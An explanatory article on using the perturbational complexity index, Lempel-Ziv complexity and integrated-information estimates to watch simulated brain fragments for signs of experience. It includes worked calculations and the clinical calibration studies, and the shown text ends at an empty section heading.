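# Perturbational complexity and integration measures on simulated brain fragments

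## What the measures are, and why anyone would run them on a simulated fragment

Clinicians use the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to judge whether a person who cannot respond may still be conscious. They send a brief magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response at the scalp, and calculate how complex that response is. PCI is the best known of a family of measures that roughly track how much the parts of a brain affect one another and how varied the brain's activity is while they do so. The calculations require only a record of which parts were active and when, which a simulated neural circuit can also provide, usually with less noise than a patient's recording.

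Suppose a team simulates a small piece of cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The piece fires in plausible ways, and nobody on the team worries about it. They simulate the neighbouring piece and join the two. Later they add some of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that constantly exchanges signals with the cortex. If they carry on for long enough, they will have most of a brain, and a good simulation of most of a brain might have experiences, some of them unpleasant. The team would like a warning before they get there. They can't look for one in behaviour, because a piece of cortex has no body to act with. They might instead compute the measures used in the clinic at each assembly stage, that is, each time they join on another piece, and watch for a rise.

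### Emulations, and building them in pieces

A brain emulation is a simulation that aims to reproduce the working of a particular brain, or part of one, from its measured structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which an emulation matches its target's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a mere simulation may match them by any means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may catch the writer's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters here because PCI and related measures are calculated from internal activity, and the diary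 model has no simulated cortex to send a pulse into.

Most neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural activity. In that sense, a fragment is a simulated piece of brain, such as a slice, column or region, that runs without the rest of the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed volume is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Recording neural activity has progressed less than mapping wiring. Researchers have recorded about half the worm's neurons at once and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, mostly too slowly to catch single spikes. Models are most complete where the data are. *Building Brains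 on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by the project lead of the 2025 report, describes a model of all 140,000 neurons of the fly brain that a Berkeley group published in 2024. When the group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. For mice, there are only models of regions, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of visual cortex.

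The same essay describes a much larger run, also from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of real speed, so it took about ten hours. The wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and each neuron had 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the human number. If size is the concern, this run was already a reason to worry, but if organisation is the concern, we would need to know how organised the network was, which a neuron count doesn't show.

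Most present models leave out neuromodulation, the slow chemical signalling that, among other things, shifts a brain between sleep and waking. This makes PCI hard to interpret when it is run on them, because clinicians trust PCI largely for its ability to separate states like those. A low value from a simulated fragment might reflect the missing neuromodulation more than the missing parts of the brain.

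The published reasons for emulating small brains first are technical. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reprints the summary of the report's final version (January 2026), which calls faithful emulation of small brains "the necessary first step" towards larger ones. In animals with fewer than a million neurons, scientists can hope to record nearly the whole brain and map its wiring, and so find out which biological details an emulation needs before anyone pays to emulate a mammal's brain.

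There is also a welfare argument for starting with fragments, though a search found no published proposal that makes it. A team that switches on a whole emulation may create a subject of experience before it can investigate whether it has. If the team adds pieces gradually instead, it can stop between them, and the early pieces lack most of what anyone thinks consciousness requires. This argument seems right, but two things complicate it.

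Simulating small brains first and simulating fragments first are different orders, and they can lead to different conclusions about which project is safer. The fly model includes, at least in outline, everything a fly's brain has, including taste, movement and whatever flies have by way of wanting. The mouse column has fewer neurons and none of that, but it is mammalian cortex. Which deserves more caution depends on whether one thinks experience comes with being a whole animal or with a certain kind of tissue. People disagree about this, and comparing neuron counts won't resolve the disagreement.

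The more serious complication is that building in stages lowers the risk only if somebody can tell when to stop. Otherwise, a gradual approach may even be worse than a sudden one, because no single step looks like the one that matters. Researchers who grow living brain tissue face a similar difficulty, since they now also join regions together, in cultures called assembloids. The Asilomar Conference's report *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) has a separate heading for the functional integration of several regions, and also discusses why existing oversight falls short.

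### What Sandberg recommended

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford who used to run neural simulations, wrote the standard treatment of the ethics. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that one evening, as he switched off his computer, he realised he was also deleting a neural network and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes, but he thought a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

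Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes him, we should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He told Live Science that this might mean using virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. He did not expect agreement on whether software can suffer, or any easy way to prove it. He thought philosophically useful evidence might not be available until a human emulation could answer questions about how it felt.

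The principle is clear for a whole simulated mouse but much less so for a partly built brain, because it is hard to identify the original to compare it with. No animal consists of two cortical columns and a bit of thalamus. The nearest natural cases are a slice of tissue in a dish, which few people worry about, and an animal with massive brain damage, which most people do worry about. At some point between the first fragment and the whole mouse, the comparison has to switch from the slice to the damaged animal, and the principle doesn't specify when.

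Other philosophers have made this ignorance central to their case. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports arguments by Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl that people who try to build conscious machines may accidentally create enormous suffering. The builders might be unable to tell when a system becomes conscious, and so might not know to stop. Metzinger wants a ban on such research, while Basl would accept milder precautions. The paper also reports the opposite doubt, from Eric Mandelbaum. If consciousness depends on the particular way neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones, a model that copies only the neurons and their connections may lack it. A measure that detected the relevant change would be useful on either view, because builders worried about suffering could use it to decide when to stop, and doubters would have a reason to take the model's consciousness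 seriously.

### Integration and differentiation

The measures rest on two ideas, integration and differentiation. Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another. In a mobile over a baby's cot, for example, touching one of the hanging animals makes the rest swing. Differentiation is the variety of distinct patterns that a system shows. The lit windows along a street show many patterns over an evening because each household works its own switches.

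The windows have almost no integration, though. Turning off the kitchen light at number 12 changes nothing at number 14. The street lamps outside don't affect each other either, but they all come on together because they share a timer. An observer who looked only for things that change in step might take them for a tightly connected system. Two simulated fragments that receive the same input can also look connected when they aren't, and anyone who infers integration from correlated activity will sooner or later make this mistake.

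The hypothesis behind PCI is that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) describes this hypothesis as the index's theoretical basis, and locates the relevant integration in the networks that link the cortex and the thalamus. The two properties are in tension. Parts that are too loosely connected act independently, while parts that drive one another too strongly synchronise and lose their variety. In a generalised epileptic seizure, for example, vast numbers of neurons fire together, and the person usually loses consciousness. On this hypothesis, a waking brain is integrated and differentiated at the same time.

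Under the hypothesis, consciousness requires both properties, but having both does not guarantee it. If this is true, a fragment that clearly lacks one of them is probably not conscious, while a fragment that has both may or may not be. The measures would still be useful to a team that wants a warning, but a low score would be better evidence that a fragment is not conscious than a high score would be that it is. A low score is good evidence only if the measure really detects the two properties in the system being tested.

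### Three kinds of measure

PCI and its variants measure a system's response to a pulse. The experimenter disturbs the system at one point and records the effects elsewhere. The system is poorly integrated if the effect stays where it started, and poorly differentiated if the effect spreads everywhere in the same form. A complex response needs both spread and variety. Because the experimenter causes the disturbance, parts that only follow a shared timer are less likely to be mistaken for integrated ones. In a simulation, the pulse is an extra current that the team injects into chosen neurons.

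An easier approach measures the variety of ongoing activity without applying a pulse. The usual tool is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads a recording from start to end, much as a file-compression program does. A team could run it on recordings it already has. Its weakness is that a set of unconnected neurons firing at random keeps producing new patterns and so scores very high.

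Direct estimates of integration measure how much the present state of the whole system determines its past or future beyond what its parts determine separately. The best known come from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a quantity of this kind, phi. Direct estimates are the closest to the concept of integration but require by far the most computation, because an exact calculation has to compare a great many ways of dividing the system, and the number of ways increases very rapidly as the system grows.

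### Three questions to keep apart

Each of these measures raises the questions of whether a team can compute it on its fragment, whether the result tracks integration there, and whether the result indicates experience. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Computing these measures on a simulated fragment is an engineering problem. The complexity measures can nearly always be computed, although the team has to make choices that clinicians have already made for patients, such as what counts as a unit and when a unit counts as active. Exact phi can be computed only for very small systems.

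A simulation has an advantage over a patient for testing whether the number tracks integration, because the team built the wiring and so knows what it is. The team can cut every connection between two fragments and check whether the number falls, or add noise and check whether the number rises when it shouldn't.

Cutting and rewiring a fragment cannot show whether the number indicates experience. In people, that link ultimately rests on their reports of what they experience, and a fragment can't give any. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the theories conflict. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend integrated information theory and conclude that a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious however detailed it was, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the machine. They apply this even to the simulated value of phi. So some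 of the people whose ideas inspired the measures would not take a high reading from an emulation as a sign that it has experiences. Functionalists, who hold that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, disagree. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adds that if consciousness also depends on a body and surroundings, a simulation can include those too. A fragment usually includes neither, so even a functionalist who thinks they matter has some reason to doubt that a simulated column of cortex feels anything.

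A team that gets a PCI of 0.4 from its simulated column, above the clinical cutoff of 0.31, has shown only that the measure can be computed there, not that the column is awake. It would also be a mistake to discard the measure because it can't prove experience. If it reliably rose with integration, it could still serve the much more modest purpose of telling researchers when to stop and think.

A literature search found no emulation project that monitors its simulations with PCI, Lempel-Ziv complexity or an estimate of phi. This is only weak evidence that none does, because the search did not cover the projects one by one and a team could do the calculation without publishing it. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey, but they want the field to adopt standard accuracy tests that include responses to controlled perturbations. A team that ran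 such tests would already have much of the data needed for a PCI-style calculation.

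## How to compute perturbational and Lempel-Ziv complexity

PCI turns the response to a pulse into a table of zeros and ones, then counts the distinct pieces needed to write it out. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) introduced the index, and the versions that keep its counting step mostly change the steps before it. A team can apply the procedure to a simulated fragment almost unchanged, but the formula at the end assumes a large table, and small fragments produce small ones.

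### From the pulse to the table

Clinicians deliver the pulse with a coil held against the head, a technique called transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), and record the response with sixty electrodes. Ongoing activity hides any single response, so they repeat the pulse, often 150 to 250 times, align the recordings to the moment of the pulse and average them. Activity unrelated to the pulse is as likely to raise the voltage as to lower it, so averaging 150 repetitions shrinks it about twelvefold (the square root of 150), while anything the pulse reliably causes keeps its size. Casali uses the first 300 milliseconds of this average.

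Each electrode picks up a mixture of the activity beneath it, so the next step is to estimate the currents at many points on the cortex, called sources, from the voltages. Many patterns of current could produce the same voltages. Casali chooses among them with a weighted minimum norm, which roughly means taking the weakest currents that fit the data. This estimation is the slow and fussy part of the clinical procedure. EBRAINS's *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, a public notebook that computes PCI, starts from source currents that the user must supply. In a simulation, the team can skip the estimation and read currents or firing rates directly from the model.

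The analyst then binarises the averaged currents. A bootstrap resamples the activity recorded before the pulse many times to estimate how large an average can get by chance when there is no pulse, and this sets the threshold. For each source and time step, the averaged current becomes a one if it is above the threshold and a zero otherwise. The result is a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each time step.

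This procedure can fail in a simulation in ways it can't in a patient. If the model has no randomness and always starts from the same state, 150 pulses give 150 identical responses and averaging them achieves nothing, so the team has to vary the background noise or the starting state. If the fragment is silent before the pulse, chance produces no activity, so the threshold drops to zero and even the smallest response counts as significant. The statistics are only meaningful if the fragment has realistic background activity.

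The team can also do something clinicians can't, which is to run the same simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the pulse and once without, and subtract one result from the other. Any difference is an effect of the pulse. This control can be too sensitive, because in a chaotic network one extra spike eventually changes activity throughout the network. The two runs then drift apart, and the difference between them ends up looking like noise. Averaging over many starting states removes most of that noise, because only effects that recur from run to run remain. It is probably better to use both subtraction and averaging.

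### Counting the pieces

To get a single number from the matrix, the analyst first flattens it into one string, for example by writing the columns one after another. The analyst then cuts the string into pieces from left to right. Each piece starts right after the previous one and is the shortest run of digits that has not occurred earlier in the string, where "earlier" covers everything up to the digit before the piece's last one. Lempel-Ziv complexity is the number of pieces, including any unfinished piece at the end of the string.

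*Lempel-Ziv complexity reference* (Ruffini, 2017) likens the Lempel-Ziv method to a programming language that can only copy and insert. Each piece of the string is in effect an instruction to copy some earlier digits and then add a new one. A repetitive string needs few instructions because each copy is long.

The raw count, c, depends on how long the string is and on how many ones it contains. Casali corrects for both:

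PCI = c × log2(L) / (L × H)

L is the number of entries in the matrix. H is the source entropy, which depends only on p, the share of entries that are ones:

H = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

H is 1 when half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 as ones become very rare or very common. For a long random string with that share of ones, c is about L × H / log2(L). PCI is therefore the count divided by the count for a random string of the same length and density. A maximally complex response should score 1, but only in the limit as L goes to infinity.

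Local responses and uniform responses should both score low, because in either case the 1s form a solid block, which can be described with few pieces. In one of Casali's volunteers, the waking response scored 0.51. In deep sleep, a weak pulse produced a brief local response (0.21) and a strong pulse produced a large wave across much of the cortex (0.23).

The formula divides by H, so a small response scores low because its ones are clustered, not because it has few of them. If a tenth of the sources switched randomly between 0 and 1 with equal probability while the rest stayed at 0, a very long recording would score about 0.35. If only a hundredth did, it would score about 0.22. A local response can therefore pass the clinical threshold of 0.31 if it is irregular enough and not too local.

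A wide and varied response can also occur without mutual influence. For example, if a hub sends signals to a hundred unconnected units with different delays, a pulse to the hub would produce a varied pattern. Pulsing several sites in turn guards against this, since a pulse to one of the hundred units would not spread. Clinicians usually keep the highest score from several sites. A team that does the same should use the same number of sites at every assembly stage, because the highest of twenty scores will tend to exceed the highest of five by chance.

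### A matrix small enough to do by hand

For example, a matrix with 4 sources and 8 time steps has 32 entries, which are read column by column. Since log2(32) is 5, the formula becomes 5c / (32H). The dots in the table separate the pieces.

| Response | Pieces | c | H | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source always on, others silent | 1 · 0 · 001 · 000100010001000100010001000 | 4 | 0.811 | 0.77 |
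| All sources on for half the time, then off | 1 · 1111111111111110 · 000000000000000 | 3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Irregular | 0 · 00001 · 00011 · 00101 · 00111 · 01011 · 01111 · 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the on-then-off response, the first 1 is new, so it forms a piece by itself. The next fifteen ones can each be copied from the digit before, so the second piece continues until the first zero, which is new. The remaining zeros can be copied in the same way. The irregular response, 00000100011001010011101011011111, never repeats a sequence of five digits, so at most four digits can be copied at a time.

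The irregular response ranks above the others, as one would hope, but the values are absurd. A single source stuck on, which is about as undifferentiated as a response can be, scores 0.77, well above the threshold for consciousness in people. The uniform response is also above the threshold, and the irregular one exceeds the supposed maximum of 1.

Any response would have passed the clinical threshold. A string that contains both a zero and a one has at least two pieces, and H is never more than 1, so the value for 32 entries can't be lower than 2 × 5 / 32, or 0.3125. A team that applied the threshold to a matrix of this size would conclude that its fragment was conscious whenever the fragment responded at all.

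The problem comes from the string's length. A matrix of 1,500 sources by 200 time steps, which is closer to the clinical scale, has 300,000 entries. The on-then-off response still divides into 3 pieces at that size, but its value falls to about 0.0002.

### Growing matrices and shuffled surrogates

This matters most to a team that adds pieces and looks for a trend. Suppose the team joins a second four-source fragment to the one in the example, and the new sources go on and off exactly as the old ones do. The matrix now has 64 entries, c is still 3, and the value drops from 0.47 to 0.28, below the clinical threshold, only because the matrix got bigger. A drop like this could easily hide a real rise in complexity at the same assembly stage.

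The usual remedy is to measure the baseline from shuffled data instead of calculating it with the formula. Randomly shuffling the entries of the binary matrix gives a surrogate with the same size and the same number of ones but no pattern. Dividing the number of pieces in the real matrix by the average number in a few hundred surrogates gives the normalized complexity.

Even single shuffles show the effect. One shuffle of the on-then-off response is 10110001011100100110100011101010, which takes 11 pieces. The formula gives it a score of 1.72, so the formula's "maximum" of 1 is far too low at this size. Dividing by the shuffle's 11 pieces gives the on-then-off response a score of 3/11, or 0.27. The irregular response also has sixteen ones, so the same shuffle works for it. It scores 8/11, or 0.73, so it is more orderly than a string of coin tosses, although it looked random. For the source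 that is always on, one shuffle is 00100001100000100100000010010001, which takes 8 pieces and lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.50.

With shuffling, a patternless response scores about 1 at any size, but scores at the bottom of the scale still depend on size. The on-then-off response takes 3 pieces whether it has 32 entries or 300,000, while its surrogates take more as the matrix grows, so the ratio falls towards zero. To compare assembly stages, the team also needs to hold the size fixed. It could draw the same number of units at random from each fragment, use the same number of time steps, and average the result over many draws. The 0.31 threshold doesn't apply to either corrected scale, because clinicians set it using the original formula on large matrices.

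Short recordings also complicate estimating entropy from Lempel-Ziv counts. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) compares four Lempel-Ziv estimators with several alternatives, partly with neuroscience in mind. It is a better starting point than PCI's formula for a team that wants an absolute entropy rather than a comparison between stages.

### Choices that move the number

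Reading the same activity in a different order can change the result. Column by column, the source that is always on scored 0.77 and the on-then-off response 0.47. Row by row, they scored 0.58 and 0.63, so their ranking reversed. The order of the rows matters too. Moving the source that is always on from the first row to the last lowers the column-by-column count from 4 to 3 and the value from 0.77 to 0.58. Casali sorts the sources by their total activity. Any fixed rule will do, as long as the team chooses it beforehand and also applies it to the surrogates. These effects should matter less in large matrices than in the small ones that small fragments produce.

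Finer time steps lower the score. If the team samples the irregular response twice as often and nothing happens between the old samples, each column appears twice. The string doubles to 64 entries, but the count rises only from 8 to 9, so the value falls from 1.25 to 0.84. Simulations often run in steps of a tenth of a millisecond or less, far finer than those of a clinical recording. Putting the raw output into the formula will therefore give a low value for almost anything that changes slowly. The team should first average the activity into time bins of, say, a few milliseconds, and use the same bins throughout.

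The threshold can be too lenient or too strict. If it is so lenient that chance alone pushes 1% of the entries over it, a matrix of 300,000 entries will contain 3,000 false ones scattered at random. A random scatter scores about 1, however sparse it is, so an unresponsive fragment would look highly complex. The threshold therefore has to be strict enough to limit false ones across the whole matrix, not just the chance of one in each entry. An easy check is to run the entire analysis on trials without a pulse, which should give a matrix with almost no ones.

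If the threshold is too strict, hardly any ones survive, and the formula fails for another reason. A 32-entry matrix whose only 1 comes first takes 3 pieces, but H is 0.2, so the value is 2.34. The problem persists in larger matrices, and a single 1 at the start of 300,000 entries scores about 2.8. Casali warns that PCI is reliable only if the pulse evokes a significant response. A team should choose a minimum H in advance and report "no response" instead of a number for anything below it.

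Software may also use a different parsing rule from PCI, which uses the one Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. Two years later they published another rule, in which a new piece has to differ only from the earlier whole pieces, and much compression software, including the common LZW algorithm, is based on it. Applied to the on-then-off response, the later rule gives 1 · 11 · 111 · 1111 · 11111 · 10 · 0 · 00 · 000 · 0000 · 00000. That is 11 pieces instead of 3, as many as the coin tosses needed under the 1976 rule. Normalisation also varies, with three versions defined in Ruffini's note alone. The term "normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity" is therefore ambiguous unless a report also gives the parsing rule and the normalisation formula.

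### PCI-ST

*A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses* (Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, 2019) replaces the binary matrix with a count of how often the response moves between states. This variant is called PCI-ST, short for "state transitions". It doesn't require estimating sources, so it works on scalp electrodes, on electrodes inside the brain and, in principle, on any set of simulated signals. The calculation starts from the averaged response and goes as follows.

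1. Break the response down into principal components, a small set of waveforms that can be mixed to reproduce every channel. Keep enough of them to account for 99% of the response's strength, and drop any that barely stand out from the activity before the pulse.
2. For each component, take every pair of moments after the pulse and work out how far apart the signal's values are. Do the same for the moments before the pulse.
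3. Choose a distance, ε. Go through the pairs and count how often the difference between two moments crosses ε, from near to far or back. Each crossing is a state transition. Average the counts separately for the response and the baseline.
4. Try many values of ε and keep the one, ε*, at which the response exceeds the baseline by most.
5. Add up the results for all the components.

In symbols, component n contributes

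ΔNST_n = T_R × [NST_res(ε*) − k × NST_base(ε*)]

NST_res and NST_base are the average numbers of transitions in the response and the baseline, T_R is the number of samples in the response, and k sets how heavily the baseline counts against the response. PCI-ST is the sum of the components' contributions, or the number of components times their average contribution. The number of components reflects how differently the channels behave, and the average contribution reflects how much each waveform goes up and down.

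Suppose a component takes the values 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 5 after the pulse and was flat before it. The distance from any one of these samples to the others, taken in order, switches between 0 and 5 three times, so the component contributes 3. If every channel follows this waveform, PCI-ST is 3, however many channels there are. If some channels follow a second, unrelated waveform with the same number of switches, PCI-ST is 6. Sampling twice as often doesn't change these values, because the extra samples add no switches.

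The method's accompanying library, *PCIST (Python and Matlab)* by renzocom, lists the settings. For scalp recordings, the baseline runs from 400 to 50 milliseconds before the pulse and the response from 0 to 300 milliseconds after it, with k at 1.2, a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 1.1 and 100 values of ε. For electrodes inside the brain, the response runs from 10 to 600 milliseconds. The score adds up transitions over the response, so a longer window allows a higher score, and results from the two settings are not directly comparable. A k of 1.2 best separated conscious from unconscious people, but it may not suit a column of simulated neurons.

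On the same recordings from healthy people, the two indices gave similar rankings (a correlation of 0.82), and PCI-ST took 0.7 seconds per session to compute, against about 270 for the original. But PCI-ST uses a different scale that isn't capped at 1. Its scores averaged about 48 in wakefulness and 14 in sleep or under anaesthesia, so the 0.31 threshold doesn't apply to it.

PCI-ST avoids the problem of short strings, but its scores still depend on the number of channels and the number of pulses averaged. Using 8 electrodes instead of 60 lowered the waking scores by more than a quarter. Averaging over more pulses raised the waking scores, up to about 150 pulses, and left the unconscious ones almost unchanged. A team therefore has to fix both numbers before it compares stages. A silent baseline is as much of a problem here as it was for the bootstrap, because the search for ε* can then choose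 a threshold low enough to count tiny ripples.

For small circuits, the worst weakness of PCI-ST is probably that ringing inflates the score. If a fragment responds to the pulse with a long, perfectly regular oscillation, every cycle adds new transitions, so PCI-ST keeps rising. The Lempel-Ziv count would stop rising after about the first cycle, because the later cycles repeat it. PCI-ST suits short responses that die away, as a living brain's usually do. An isolated piece of simulated cortex may well ring for much longer, in which case the team should look at the traces before trusting the score.

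### Lempel-Ziv complexity without a pulse

The same Lempel-Ziv count also works on spontaneous activity. The team takes a stretch of unperturbed simulation, binarises each channel, flattens the matrix into one sequence, counts the pieces that the Lempel-Ziv algorithm divides it into, and compares that count with the counts from surrogate data.

Without a pulse, there is no pre-pulse baseline to compare with, so the threshold becomes more arbitrary. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, used a fixed firing rate as the cutoff in a simulated brain. For human scalp recordings, they rescaled each electrode's signal by its own variability and set the cutoff at three standard deviations. A fixed rate separates active regions from quiet regions, while a cutoff at three standard deviations picks out rare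 extremes, so few entries are 1. A cutoff at each channel's median would make half of the entries 1 and keep H at 1, but it would treat a nearly silent channel like a busy one.

The count doesn't distinguish noise from interaction, so it can mislead a team that is watching for rising integration. Unconnected neurons that fire like coin tosses already score about 1, the top of the scale. If the team connects them and each keeps firing at the same average rate, the score can only stay level or fall, at least in a long recording, because activity in one neuron now helps to predict activity in another. The score could therefore fall even when the team has successfully joined two fragments.

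The spontaneous count can also rise. In the simulated brain of Breyton and colleagues, it jumped when the coupling between regions passed a certain strength. With weak coupling and little noise, most regions were nearly silent, and stronger coupling made them active. A trend in the spontaneous count therefore has no fixed meaning, because its direction depends on what the parts were doing before they were joined.

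A slightly better surrogate shifts each channel in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, instead of shuffling everything. This keeps each channel's activity intact and disrupts only the timing between channels. If the count for the real data is clearly lower than the count for the shifted data, the channels are coordinated, though possibly by a shared input rather than by one another.

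According to *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), measures of spontaneous activity capture statistical dependencies, while measures that use a controlled perturbation reveal causal ones. Telling the two apart therefore requires an intervention. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity is still a useful quick first look, but a team that has already built the fragment should also inject a current into it, since this takes little extra work in a simulation.

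## How the index was calibrated on people and carried over to animals

Researchers calibrated PCI by computing it in people whose state they already knew, because the formula alone doesn't determine which values go with consciousness. The threshold of 0.31 comes from that work. A team that applies the index to a fragment needs to know who those people were and how the researchers decided which of them were conscious.

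### The first ranges

Casali computed PCI for 208 recording sessions from 52 people. Thirty-two were healthy volunteers, 24 of whom also had sessions in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic. The other 20 had come out of a coma after severe brain injury and were in one of four conditions. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients sometimes do something purposeful, such as fixing their eyes on an object. Patients who have emerged from the minimally conscious state can communicate again, though with severe impairments. Locked-in patients are aware but can communicate only by moving their eyes.

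| Condition | People | Lowest to highest PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
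| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Sleep and the three drugs work in different ways, but all lowered PCI to about the same level, so the fall is unlikely to be a side effect of one drug. In the awake volunteers, PCI did not change significantly with which of five cortical areas the researchers stimulated, how strong the pulse was (within the range they used), or whether the volunteers' eyes were open. The stimulation site does matter in an injured brain, because a pulse to damaged cortex can give a misleading score.

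The gap between 0.31 and 0.44 in healthy people makes the index look a little better than it is, because it leaves out intermediate states. Under light propofol, when the volunteers responded only to a loud voice or a prod, their scores fell inside the gap. One volunteer who was drifting off to sleep also scored inside it, at 0.39. The same person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. The gap also did not hold in other recordings of fully awake people. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, found values from 0.32 to 0.64 in 20 healthy volunteers. The lowest of these waking values is only 0.01 above the highest unconscious value in the table.

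PCI also shouldn't be read as the amount of consciousness somebody has. Patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state averaged 0.43, slightly less than the lowest score from a healthy waking volunteer in the same study. They could communicate, so they were certainly conscious. Their lower scores may be due more to brain damage than to dimmer experience.

The 208 sessions are weaker evidence than sessions from 208 different people would be. Eight volunteers supplied 72 of them, and 57 came from experiments that had already been published. Casali calls the study hypothesis-generating. In the anaesthesia sessions, the researchers counted volunteers as unconscious once they stopped responding to mild prodding or shaking. This is another weakness, because the index is supposed to detect consciousness without relying on behaviour, and people who are dreaming don't respond to much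 either.

### Unresponsive but dreaming

Ketamine can separate consciousness from responsiveness, because people under it often become completely unresponsive and afterwards describe dreams. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, gave eighteen healthy volunteers one of the three drugs, six per drug, until they no longer responded. If PCI followed only responsiveness, it should have been low in all eighteen.

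The index ranged from 0.20 to 0.30 under propofol and from 0.08 to 0.24 under xenon. Under ketamine it ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, which was not significantly different from the values for the same six people awake (0.41 to 0.58). When they woke, all six described long, vivid dreams that had a storyline and no connection to the room they were lying in. None of the twelve people given propofol or xenon described any experience, although one in the xenon group had an impression of having felt something just before waking.

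Under ketamine, the spontaneous recordings would have been a poorer guide than the response to the pulse, which still looked like a waking one. Ketamine increased the slow brain waves usually associated with deep sleep and anaesthesia, though less than the other two drugs did.

The volunteers gave their reports only after waking, which makes the reports less reliable, since people forget dreams and sometimes invent them, as Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the six ketamine volunteers also hallucinated as they woke up, so some of what they described might date from then. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all twelve people in the other groups had dreamed and forgotten, but a drug that wipes out memory would probably do so in all of them. The ketamine result is good evidence that an unresponsive person with a high PCI can be having experiences, but weaker evidence that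 one with a low PCI isn't.

### Setting the threshold

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues set the cutoff in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), using 150 people who could say, then or later, whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and the unconscious ones were deep sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon.

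The cutoff was chosen with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows, for each candidate value, the share of conscious cases that score above it (the sensitivity) and the share of unconscious cases that do not (the specificity). Lowering the cutoff normally identifies more conscious people correctly but also misclassifies more unconscious ones as conscious. Here, a cutoff of 0.31 avoided this trade-off, with both sensitivity and specificity at 100%.

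That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same people they tested it on. Even a cutoff fixed in advance that made no mistakes on 150 people could have a true error rate of about 2%. And when two groups separate completely, any cutoff between them works equally well, so 0.31 is a convenient dividing line, and there is no reason to think that something in the brain changes at that value.

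The patients were a fairer test of the cutoff because their data had not been used to choose it. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Of 43 vegetative patients, 13 had no significant response to the pulse, 21 had low scores, and 9 scored above the cutoff, in the range of the conscious people.

Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have kept a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour didn't reveal, but their high scores may also be false alarms. The patients couldn't report whether they were conscious, so nobody can calculate how often the index is wrong about people like them. The results from the 150 favour the first reading, because none of those people scored that high while unconscious. But everyone among the 150 could communicate at some point, so the group included nobody who was permanently unconscious. If some kinds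 of brain damage abolish experience but leave the response to a pulse complex, the calibration would not have shown it.

### A second hospital

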